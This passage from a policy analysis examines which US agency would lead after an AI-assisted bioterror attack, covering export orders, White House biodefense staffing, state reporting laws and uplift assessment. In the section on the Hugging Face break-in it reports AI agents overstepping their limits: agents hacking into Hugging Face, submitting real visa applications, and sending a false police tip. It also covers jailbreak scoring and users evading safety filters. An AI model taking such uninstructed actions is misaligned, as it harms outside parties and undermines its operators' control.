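The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. This limits only what that section authorizes, although the National Law Review reads it as a prohibition. Another section preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Lutnick relied on the 2018 export control act, so his letter did not formally contradict the order.

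In practice the difference may not matter much to a company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Spencer Fane's lawyers thought the June letter made the voluntary process coercive. They noted that OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, after a government request.

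The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centers serve as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The NIST proposal would give Commerce a larger role, but still only in cybersecurity.

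### Objections to a Commerce lead

Commerce could not run the response to an attack, because it has no doctors to send to hospitals and no stockpile of antibiotics. Its Bureau of Industry and Security has criminal investigators, but they pursue export violations. Commerce's supporters would have a stronger case if they conceded this and argued only that it should lead on the AI side of the incident, since FEMA's annex leaves open who would do so.

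A second objection is that Commerce exists to promote American business, so it might be reluctant to restrict one of the country's most successful industries. Kessler gave critics some support in July when he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the department had just shown that it can be tough on a company by shutting down a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

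Its consistency is more doubtful. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the export order as further punishment. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities.

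Commerce may have had good reasons to start with Anthropic, but it did not publish them or have to persuade other departments. State, Defense and Energy normally review export license applications, but Kessler confirmed that the Fable letter had not gone through that review. After a biological attack, the public would need to trust the government's judgment about which model was dangerous, and a private letter to a company that officials had criticized for months would be a poor way to earn that trust.

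The legal objection is probably the most serious. Until June, Commerce had consistently held that using software over the internet was not an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

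The *Harvard Law Review* essay explains that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. Commerce's best reply is that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. But giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

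Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the authority plausible, although he also doubts that remote use is an export. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the customer sued, so the lawsuit may never settle the question. Lutnick could therefore send another letter at any time, and the legal arguments on both sides would be the same. Anthropic obeyed the first letter while publicly objecting to it, and another company facing criminal penalties would probably do the same, so a weak legal basis might be enough in an emergency. Lasting rules would need a stronger one, which some bills in Congress would give Commerce.

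### Commerce in the example case

The FBI would probably call CAISI within days, once agents had read enough of the suspect's conversations to see that the model had answered technical questions. CAISI would first need to know exactly which version he had used, because developers often change their models and safeguards, and the current product might behave differently from the one he used months earlier.

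CAISI's researchers could then put his questions to that version, a copy without safeguards, rival models and an ordinary search engine. Biologists from the TRAINS agencies would judge whether the answers were correct and whether they would have saved him time or prevented a mistake. If a weaker model or a few web searches gave the same help, restricting this model would achieve little. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Fable within about two weeks. The comparison would be harder in biology because researchers could not safely test a recipe for a weapon the way they can test a piece of code.

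Anthropic and several other companies have proposed a way to score jailbreaks. They designed it for hacking, but CAISI could also use it in a biological case. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people could find it. A jailbreak that anyone could copy from a public forum would be more urgent than one that had taken the suspect weeks to develop.

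Meanwhile, the developer could search its records for other users asking similar questions and tighten the model's safeguards. CAISI could check whether the changes worked. If the developer refused to make them, Lutnick could threaten another export order, though it would raise the same legal doubts as the first. The White House might also take over the negotiations through its Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force it announced in October 2026.

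If the suspect had downloaded an open-weight model, CAISI could start testing it without waiting for the developer, provided the FBI shared the questions he had asked it. CAISI could tell the government how dangerous the model was and warn the websites that hosted it. But Commerce would have no legal way to stop people who already had a copy from using it.

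## The case for the White House

In the example case, agencies could disagree within hours. The FBI might want the developer to leave the AI model unchanged while investigators looked for accomplices who were still using it. CAISI might want the developer to fix it at once. HHS might want to tell doctors what the suspect had tried to make, and the FBI might object that this would alert anyone who had helped him. Each agency would have a good reason, and none could overrule the others, but the President could because all of them work for him.

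The strongest argument for running the response from the White House is that someone above the FBI, HHS and Commerce would have to combine their information and choose between their priorities. The FBI would have the chat record, HHS would know about the patients and Commerce would understand the model. In NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a former official said that "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge". The President needs no new law to run the response this way, and FEMA's annex already calls for a White House coordinator when a biological incident involves several departments.

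### Who wants the White House in charge

Most people who favor a White House lead want one for biological threats in general, with AI as one reason among several. The best-known group is the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which former lawmakers and senior officials set up in 2014. Its first blueprint, in 2015, proposed putting the vice president in charge because the vice president has direct access to the president and isn't tied to any one department.

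The commission now works at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, from September 2026, recommends putting a different official, the national security advisor, in charge of biodefense and giving the advisor more staff. It also calls for a new National Biodefense Strategy to replace the 2022 version, a stronger FBI capacity to trace biological attacks, and action on the commission's 2024 blueprint.

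The national security advisor already runs the process for settling disputes between departments, so the advisor is in principle a sensible choice to lead the response. But KFF lists Marco Rubio as both national security advisor and Secretary of State. During an attack in the United States, he would probably have to leave most of the daily work to a deputy, who would have less authority over Cabinet members.

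Harvard's August 2026 report offers broader support for central direction. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation as parts of one problem. Their strategy covers safeguards on AI models and biological data, disease monitoring, tracing attackers, emergency response and supply chains. No department has authority over all of that, so someone would have to coordinate it. Several contributors have done similar work. Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser, Beth Cameron ran the biodefense office at the National Security Council (NSC), and Ashish Jha coordinated the COVID-19 response. They know how disputes between agencies arise, but as former White House officials they may also be inclined to favor White House leadership.

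Recent presidents have tended to coordinate the response to health crises from the White House, regardless of existing plans. In October 2014, after doctors diagnosed Ebola in a patient in Dallas, President Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer and political aide with no medical background, to coordinate the response. In January 2020, President Trump put his health secretary, Alex Azar, in charge of the coronavirus task force, then replaced Azar with Vice President Mike Pence within a month. Both Klain and Pence started work after the crisis had begun.

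### The biodefense staff

Two White House bodies would normally coordinate the response. The NSC's staff bring departments together and send unresolved disputes to the Cabinet and the President. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in December 2022, advises the President on outbreaks and coordinates federal preparations for them.

Congress meant the pandemic office to be permanent. According to STAT News' *Pandemic response gets a permanent new home at the White House* (2023), the law provided for a director appointed by the President and up to 25 staff. KFF Health News reported that the office opened in July 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general. Goodman reports in *As bird flu continues to spread* that it held regular meetings with other agencies on bird flu until President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

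Think Global Health reported that the office's whole staff had left by the end of June, although the law still required the administration to maintain the office. It also found that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, was the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response and never led the office, although several news outlets had named him its new director. He resigned in July 2025.

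The office was empty for about a year. In July 2026 the administration brought in Sara Brenner from HHS to run it, and Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Former officials told NOTUS that both were capable but that Brenner could not run the office as "an army of one". NOTUS reported that the office had 15 people at its peak, while Goodman gave a figure of about 20.

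On August 17 The Washington Post reported that as many as 30 people had worked on biological security across the White House by the end of Biden's term, and that at times under Trump nobody there had worked on it full time. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). The figure of 30 is probably higher than the others because it includes staff from the NSC as well as the pandemic office.

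Each of the Post's figures comes from three of four unnamed former officials. The Atlantic Council and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* repeated the Post's reporting, so neither independently confirms it. Still, NOTUS had found a similar decline a month earlier, and the White House official who replied to the Post did not address questions about the staffing changes.

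The Post's sources also said that the people who had filled the gap were a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organization RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor. In a suspected attack, someone without a clearance could not read the classified intelligence.

The shortage seems to have delayed policy. The administration was supposed to revise the rules on synthesis screening by August 2025, but the new policy did not come out until November 2026. Guidelines on research that could make pathogens more dangerous were also due in 2025 but still unfinished in July 2026, though officials had released a policy by mid-August. A former official told NOTUS that the people working on these issues kept leaving.

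The Atlantic Council defends one part of the reorganization, the move of pandemic planning into the NSC. It points out that every administration arranges this work differently, and that a separate pandemic office had divided pandemic planning from the rest of biodefense. Combining the two makes sense for an AI-enabled attack, which officials might at first mistake for a natural outbreak. But the Atlantic Council thinks the cuts have left too few people to do the combined job.

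There are some signs of renewed interest. The Post reported that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. It also cited a Politico report of a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, five days after ordering federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The announcement followed several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, acted outside their instructions. Some had tried to hack into federal databases, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

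The chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hindustan Times reports that the charter names three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

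Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The Associated Press confirmed in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

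Press accounts name no health official among the group's members, though they may not give the full list. That is odd, because Hindustan Times lists biosecurity among the areas the group will examine, along with energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the group agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that people can use for good or harm, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The other two are cybersecurity and control of AI models.

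The group adopted its charter at the same meeting, which started a 120-day period for producing recommendations. By that count, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The recommendations are supposed to cover the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible costs of excessive regulation. None seem to have come out by early November. A White House statement in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), dated November 8, mentioned only the report Trump had commissioned.

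The group's clearest position so far is on incident reporting. In October its leaders said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Michael is now designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Under the charter, the group is still considering whether the law should require such reports. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will look at how to improve the federal response under existing authorities. Stan reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. For now, the demand for immediate disclosure seems to rest on political pressure.

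### Who took charge after the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, an incident unrelated to biology tested the government's response to an AI emergency. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

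It is unclear which federal agency, if any, led the response that month. Breaking into a computer is a federal crime, so the FBI could have opened a case without announcing it. The detailed public accounts came from OpenAI and two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Federal officials took public steps only later, and several of those steps concerned AI incidents in general.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Power behind it |
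|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in | Congressional oversight |
| September 29 | President Trump | Signed an accord with AI companies on policing themselves | Voluntary |
| September 30 | FTC | Confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Consumer protection law, with power to demand documents |
| By October 9 | Super Intelligence Force | Told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm | No legal duty announced |
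| October 15 | Super Intelligence Force | Put Michael in charge of a reporting system | Assignment within the executive branch |
| October 16 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Published practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing | Voluntary |

The FTC had the strongest legal power on this list, but its investigation can't have started in response to OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the break-in. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before the disclosure.

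The task force made its demand about 12 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but a different case prompted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes that case. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

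In another test, a model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. A government coordinator could not have acted sooner, because Anthropic did not know about the tip.

The October 16 practices are the most detailed federal advice on such incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include ways to shut agents down quickly, and Hoefer notes that they call for preserving evidence and reporting near-misses. CAISI helped write them under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

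These practices would probably not cover the example case. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Actions directed by an attacker count as instructed, and so would a model's answers to a suspect's questions about a pathogen. The case might fit Michael's broader reporting system if the suspect had used a jailbreak, but it is less clear what the developer would have to report if the model had answered him without one.

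Hoefer also points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time can help prevent the next incident, but it can help a prosecutor or someone suing the company too. A developer facing possible charges would have as much reason to withhold information from the White House as from the FBI.

The Hugging Face case is an imperfect guide to a biological attack. The FBI and HHS already have plans for responding to one and would start work immediately, so a slow start would mainly affect the AI side of the response. The government may also move faster next time, because it now has the Super Intelligence Force, which did not exist in July.

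### Objections to a White House lead

The staff shortage is serious but partly fixable. The White House can borrow experts from departments within days, as it did with Brenner. But in an attack, they would come from the teams at the CDC, the FBI and the national laboratories already handling it. They would also have to learn who does what while the emergency was under way. Biden's pandemic office wrote a playbook for outbreaks and passed it to the NSC when the office closed. A former official told NOTUS that the administration had apparently retrieved the playbook, but was unsure how closely anyone was following it.

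The White House could also have a dispute over who leads. An AI-enabled attack would fall to the NSC and the pandemic office as a biological emergency, and to the Super Intelligence Force as an AI incident. Rubio would have a claim to run the first group and Clayton already chairs the Force, but it is unclear how the two would work together. Clayton's position might be awkward if the suspect were American, because intelligence agencies face strict limits on collecting information about US citizens. In that case, he would have to act as the President's AI coordinator and leave the investigation to the FBI.

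These structures may not last, either. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. Even authorization might not be enough, since the pandemic office stood empty for a year although Congress had created it by law.

Putting the White House in charge could make the findings about the AI model less credible. The Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported in November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has no permanent director and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and it has stopped publishing its research. Supporters of the change think closer contact with the President could bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften CAISI's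 findings to please the industry.

That fear would be reasonable after an attack, because the President has signed an accord with some AI companies and has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Many people would doubt a White House judgment about whose model had helped the attacker. The criminal case is also delicate because, since Watergate, administrations have generally limited White House contact with prosecutors about individual cases to keep politics out of them. The White House could settle a disagreement over whether to warn hospitals without deciding whom to charge, but those decisions would be hard to separate if the developer were a suspect.

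The most basic limit is legal. The President can order departments to act, but he generally needs a statute to bind a private company, and Congress usually gives an agency the power to write detailed rules. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defense, to require developers to report on their most powerful models. The reports went to the Commerce Department, which also had to work out the details. Commerce had proposed a rule for regular reporting but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

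A White House coordinator would therefore be most useful for a few decisions in the first days, such as whether to warn the public before the FBI had found every accomplice, or whether to press the developer to suspend its model. In the example case, with one suspect in custody and few or no patients, the FBI could handle almost everything else. If the outbreak spread, or investigators found that other users were getting the same help, the President would probably appoint a coordinator within days. That person might have only Brenner, Idowu and a few borrowed specialists to advise on the biology.

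## How the facts of the incident would shift the lead

The example case suits the FBI because it begins with a suspect and a computer, though a real incident might begin with neither. Changing only one fact usually leaves the FBI with the operational lead, but it can change the likely regulator and the most exposed target.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose doctors in two cities report the same rare illness and nobody knows the cause. HHS would lead the federal response, and the FBI would join as soon as officials suspected a crime. Without a suspect or a computer to examine, nobody would have much reason to consider AI. Demands for new rules would probably focus on laboratories that worked with the same pathogen. After COVID-19, the possibility of a laboratory accident helped bring about tighter federal limits on research with dangerous pathogens, even though scientists and intelligence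 agencies still disagree about where the virus came from. HHS would have the best claim to enforce new laboratory rules because it already inspects laboratories under the select agent program.

A plot that police stop before any release is almost entirely a criminal matter. The FBI would lead, and HHS would advise on the seized material. With no patients to cover, reporters would probably focus on the chat record, so the developer might face more pressure than after an attack with casualties, when people would also ask about hospitals and laboratories. Commerce would be a natural choice to oversee any new duties on developers because CAISI already tests their models. But Congress has less reason to act when nobody has been hurt, so a foiled plot could easily lead to no new rules.

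If a foreign government had sponsored the suspect, the FBI would still run the investigation inside the United States. But the White House would hold the operational lead in practice, because the biggest decisions would be about sanctions, diplomacy or military force. Jay Clayton's position as intelligence chief would be an advantage here, although it would be awkward in a case against an American acting alone. Commerce's export powers would also fit better, since they are meant for foreign users, but it would still be unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The developer would have to explain how a hostile government got access to its product. However, a government laboratory would have its own experts, so the model might have added very little.

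If the attacker had used a model with downloadable weights, the FBI would still lead, but it would have no user account to search. Because nobody could recall the copies, regulators would focus on steps that an attacker cannot complete on a computer, such as buying DNA. New rules might apply to DNA suppliers even if the public mostly blamed the company that released the weights, especially if that company were abroad.

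The last variation replaces the chatbot with a biological design tool, an AI model that proposes new DNA sequences or proteins. The FBI would still lead, but design files reveal less about a person's intentions than a conversation does. Someone also has to physically make and test the design before anyone knows whether it works, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out.

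Federal policy already focuses on that physical step. The November 2026 policy on synthesis screening puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. DNA suppliers would therefore be the easiest target after an attack, even if they had followed the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current screening software might not detect some AI-designed sequences.

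The table below is analysis, not official policy. The operational lead column follows existing plans fairly closely, while the other two columns are predictions about what Congress and the public would do.

| Changed fact | Operational lead | Likely regulatory lead | Most exposed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the example case) | FBI | Commerce, if Congress gives it the power | The model's developer |
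| Outbreak of unknown cause | HHS, with the FBI once officials suspect a crime | HHS | Laboratories that hold the pathogen |
| Plot stopped before release | FBI | Commerce, or nobody | The model's developer |
| Foreign sponsor | White House, with the FBI investigating | Commerce, through export controls | Developers with foreign users |
| Downloadable model | FBI | Commerce for new models, HHS for materials | The company that released the weights, or DNA suppliers if it is abroad |
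| Biological design tool | FBI | HHS and Commerce, through rules on DNA orders | DNA suppliers |

The lead could also change during a single incident. An outbreak of unknown cause would closely resemble the example once police found a suspect and searched his home.

### How anyone would learn that AI was involved

Investigators would most likely learn about the model from the suspect's devices. A search could turn up saved conversations, an account login or the files of a downloaded model. If the suspect had deleted the conversations, agents would need to know which company to ask for copies. The FBI would already be in charge by then, so this discovery would do little to change the operational lead.

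The AI developer might notice earlier. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes a case that began in May, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Staff investigated, banned the accounts, and shared their findings with government authorities and other AI companies, but the accounts' operator regained access within days.

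Monitoring can also miss whole groups of users. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Even a filter that works perfectly checks only what someone types, so a developer may not know whether a customer has a laboratory or biological materials.

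A tip could come from a relative, a coworker or a supplier who thought an order looked strange. It could also come from inside the AI company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that because the duties in California's frontier AI law are binding, the law's whistleblower protections apply when an employee reports that a company has broken them. An employee who saw managers ignore a reportable incident would have a legal reason to speak up and some protection from retaliation.

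### Who the developer has to tell

California and New York both require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The deadlines below come from Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

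| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |

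Neither law would clearly cover the example case. The deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which generally means harm from a "catastrophic risk" when a customer misuses a model. The two states define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A model can create that risk in several ways, including by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

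A foiled plot causes no such harm. An attack that made a dozen people ill probably doesn't cause enough harm either, although a lawyer could argue that a plan to kill hundreds was a catastrophic risk even if it mostly failed. The 24-hour rule doesn't cover these cases, because it applies only to incidents that already meet the definition. A developer could still choose to call the FBI, and the FBI would probably contact the developer after an arrest anyway.

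The definition also excludes information that was publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. That exclusion is reasonable, but it means a developer must roughly judge the uplift before it knows whether it has to report. In New York the 72 hours start only when the developer has enough facts to support a reasonable belief, and a cautious legal department could take a long time to decide that it does. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one.

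Both laws also apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most biological design tools are probably too specialized or too small to qualify.

An incident report filed with a state might never reach the federal government. California can share reports with the federal government and New York can share them with other government bodies, but neither has to. Both states also let their agencies accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict.

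There does not yet seem to be a general federal duty for AI developers to report misuse of their models. The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that Congress had not passed a law creating broad authority to regulate AI, and the Super Intelligence Force is still considering whether reporting should be mandatory. Anthropic's June promise to the Commerce Department to report malicious activity binds only Anthropic. Actively concealing a known felony is a federal crime, but staying silent generally isn't. A developer whose model helped someone grow a select agent may not have to tell any federal agency, although a laboratory that loses a vial of the same pathogen must tell the government immediately.

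### How investigators would judge uplift

The chat record shows what the suspect asked, what the model answered and when it refused. Investigators could compare the dates of the chats with those of his purchases and notes. If he bought the wrong equipment in March, the model pointed out the mistake in April and he ordered a replacement the next day, the model clearly helped him.

Most of the record would be harder to interpret. It would not show what he already knew from a biology degree, what he read elsewhere, or what he would have worked out in another week. It would also be weak evidence of whether he could follow the advice, because laboratory skill comes largely from practice.

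Judging uplift properly requires comparing what the man did with the model to what he could have done without it. CAISI's quick check against other models and a search engine would show whether the same information was available elsewhere, but not whether this man would have found or understood it.

A better comparison would be a controlled trial. Researchers would recruit people with about the same training as the suspect, give half of them the version of the model he used and the other half only ordinary internet access, and compare how well the groups completed a laboratory task with a harmless organism. They would need enough people to separate the effect of the model from differences in talent and luck. The trial would take months, and the result would still be an average, while the suspect might have been much better or much worse than the people in the trial.

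*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organization GovAI, sets out a method for estimating overall risk from the results of model tests, using historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of similar events. Officials could use such an estimate to decide whether to restrict a model. But the estimate covers many possible attackers, so it could not establish how much a model helped a particular one.

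No agency seems to have all the staff for this work. CAISI has the most relevant experience with models, so it would be the most sensible agency to run the comparison, using the FBI's chat record and biologists borrowed from other agencies. It would probably still need outside researchers for a full trial. The developer could work faster, but it would be judging its own product, possibly while prosecutors were deciding whether to charge the company.

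### What the pathogen can and cannot reveal

Microbial forensics is the study of a pathogen as evidence. Scientists read its genome and compare it with samples from patients, animals and laboratory collections. A close match can identify the strain and sometimes point to a particular laboratory's stock. Chemical traces may show how someone grew or dried the material, and unusual stretches of DNA may show that someone edited the genome.

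Testing the organism would not normally reveal whether the attacker used AI, because a chatbot supplies information, which leaves no mark on the organism. If two people grow the same bacterium by the same method, one following a chatbot and the other a textbook, their samples will look the same. In the anthrax case, the FBI needed laboratory records and interviews to connect the spores to a person. To connect a pathogen to an AI model, it would need the chat record or a witness.

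A design tool could be a partial exception. If the pathogen contained a sequence unlike anything known in nature, scientists might suspect that software had designed it, and a matching file on the suspect's computer would be strong evidence. Without the file, they might be unable to tell which tool the suspect had used, or whether a skilled biologist had produced the sequence by older methods.

Investigators could also use forensics to correct a mistaken reading of the chat record. Someone might have had alarming conversations about a pathogen shortly before an unrelated outbreak. If the genome of the pathogen taken from patients did not match anything in that person's possession, investigators would have good reason to doubt that the person caused the outbreak.

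### Anthropic's report on working scientists

These records can be ambiguous even to the company that holds them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists in places it does not serve got around its restrictions and used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. It called these users "working scientists", did not claim that they intended harm, and withheld their names and countries.

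One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research could help health officials recognize a dangerous strain early but could also help someone create one. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical, partly because the company's filters had confined the researcher to older, weaker models. A prosecutor could emphasize the subject and the researcher's efforts to stay anonymous, while a defense lawyer could emphasize the researcher's credible institution and the ordinary help with data and writing.

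In another case, one of Anthropic's more capable models took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The draft covered the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The filters did not block it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although knowing how to do that can also help someone strengthen one. The model did much more of the thinking than in the bird flu case, but the stated purpose was less worrying. Ranking the two cases by number of messages or by a list of alarming words would probably have put them in the wrong order for uplift.

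These cases were a small part of what Anthropic found when it searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". The search found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic did not treat the cases as evidence that an AI-assisted attack was imminent.

Intent may be impossible to determine from the record. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like normal research. The scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. The September report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, in which most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

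Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's judgments because the company withheld so much identifying detail, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. The public may also remember the accusation better than the caveats. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* included the company's statement about intent, but only below a headline about weapons.

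If the suspect in the example case were a working scientist with a record like one of these who had never mentioned hurting anyone, the FBI might see no crime to investigate, and HHS would have no patients to treat. The government might not hear about him unless someone at the developer decided to call.

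## Does the lead agency decide who gets regulated?

An agency tends to describe a problem in terms of the tools it has. HHS inspects laboratories and funds research, so it might treat the example case as a problem of pathogens and ask how the suspect got one. The Commerce Department tests AI models and has forced two of them offline, so it might treat the same case as a problem of models and ask why the model answered the suspect. If Congress and the press accepted the lead agency's description, new rules would fall on laboratories if HHS led and on AI developers if Commerce did.

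For the regulatory lead, the claim is almost true by definition, since an agency with power over laboratories will regulate laboratories. It is less obvious for the operational lead, where it would mean that whoever runs the emergency shapes the later rules before Congress has given anyone new power. In the example case that would be the FBI, which has no regulatory tools and relies on prosecution. If the claim is right, the case should produce new criminal offenses and longer sentences, but few new rules for laboratories or developers.

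### Who owns a public problem

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield gave the classic account of this process in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drinking and driving in the United States. In his terms, a group owns a public problem if it can shape how everyone else defines it. Ownership can pass from one group to another. Protestant churches owned the alcohol problem until Prohibition failed, and specialists in alcoholism later took much of it over.

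Gusfield distinguished owning a problem from causal responsibility, which concerns what brought it about, and political responsibility, which concerns who must do something about it. An owner can influence both. A fatal crash might be due to a drunk driver, a car that protected its passengers badly, or a bar that customers could reach only by road. Americans mostly blamed the driver, so dealing with the problem fell to police and courts, and carmakers and town planners faced less pressure. Gusfield thought blaming the driver was a choice that people had come to see as a fact. He also noticed that some industries work hard to avoid owning a problem.

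The example case offers a similar choice of causes: the suspect, the model that advised him, the company that sold him materials, or the laboratory the pathogen came from. Each could be a true cause, and each suggests a different agency.

Political scientists have found that agencies do not always want more territory. James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than growth, and turn down tasks that don't fit their main mission or could embarrass them. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI away from drug enforcement. Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), described each agency as having a heartland where it dominates policy and, further out, a no-man's land where several agencies have some influence but none is in control. The AI side of a biological attack is currently in that no-man's land.

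If Wilson is right, a lead agency might instead describe the incident narrowly to avoid the AI question. The CDC's refusal to test the vials at the Reedley laboratory looks more like the reluctance Wilson describes than an attempt to gain jurisdiction.

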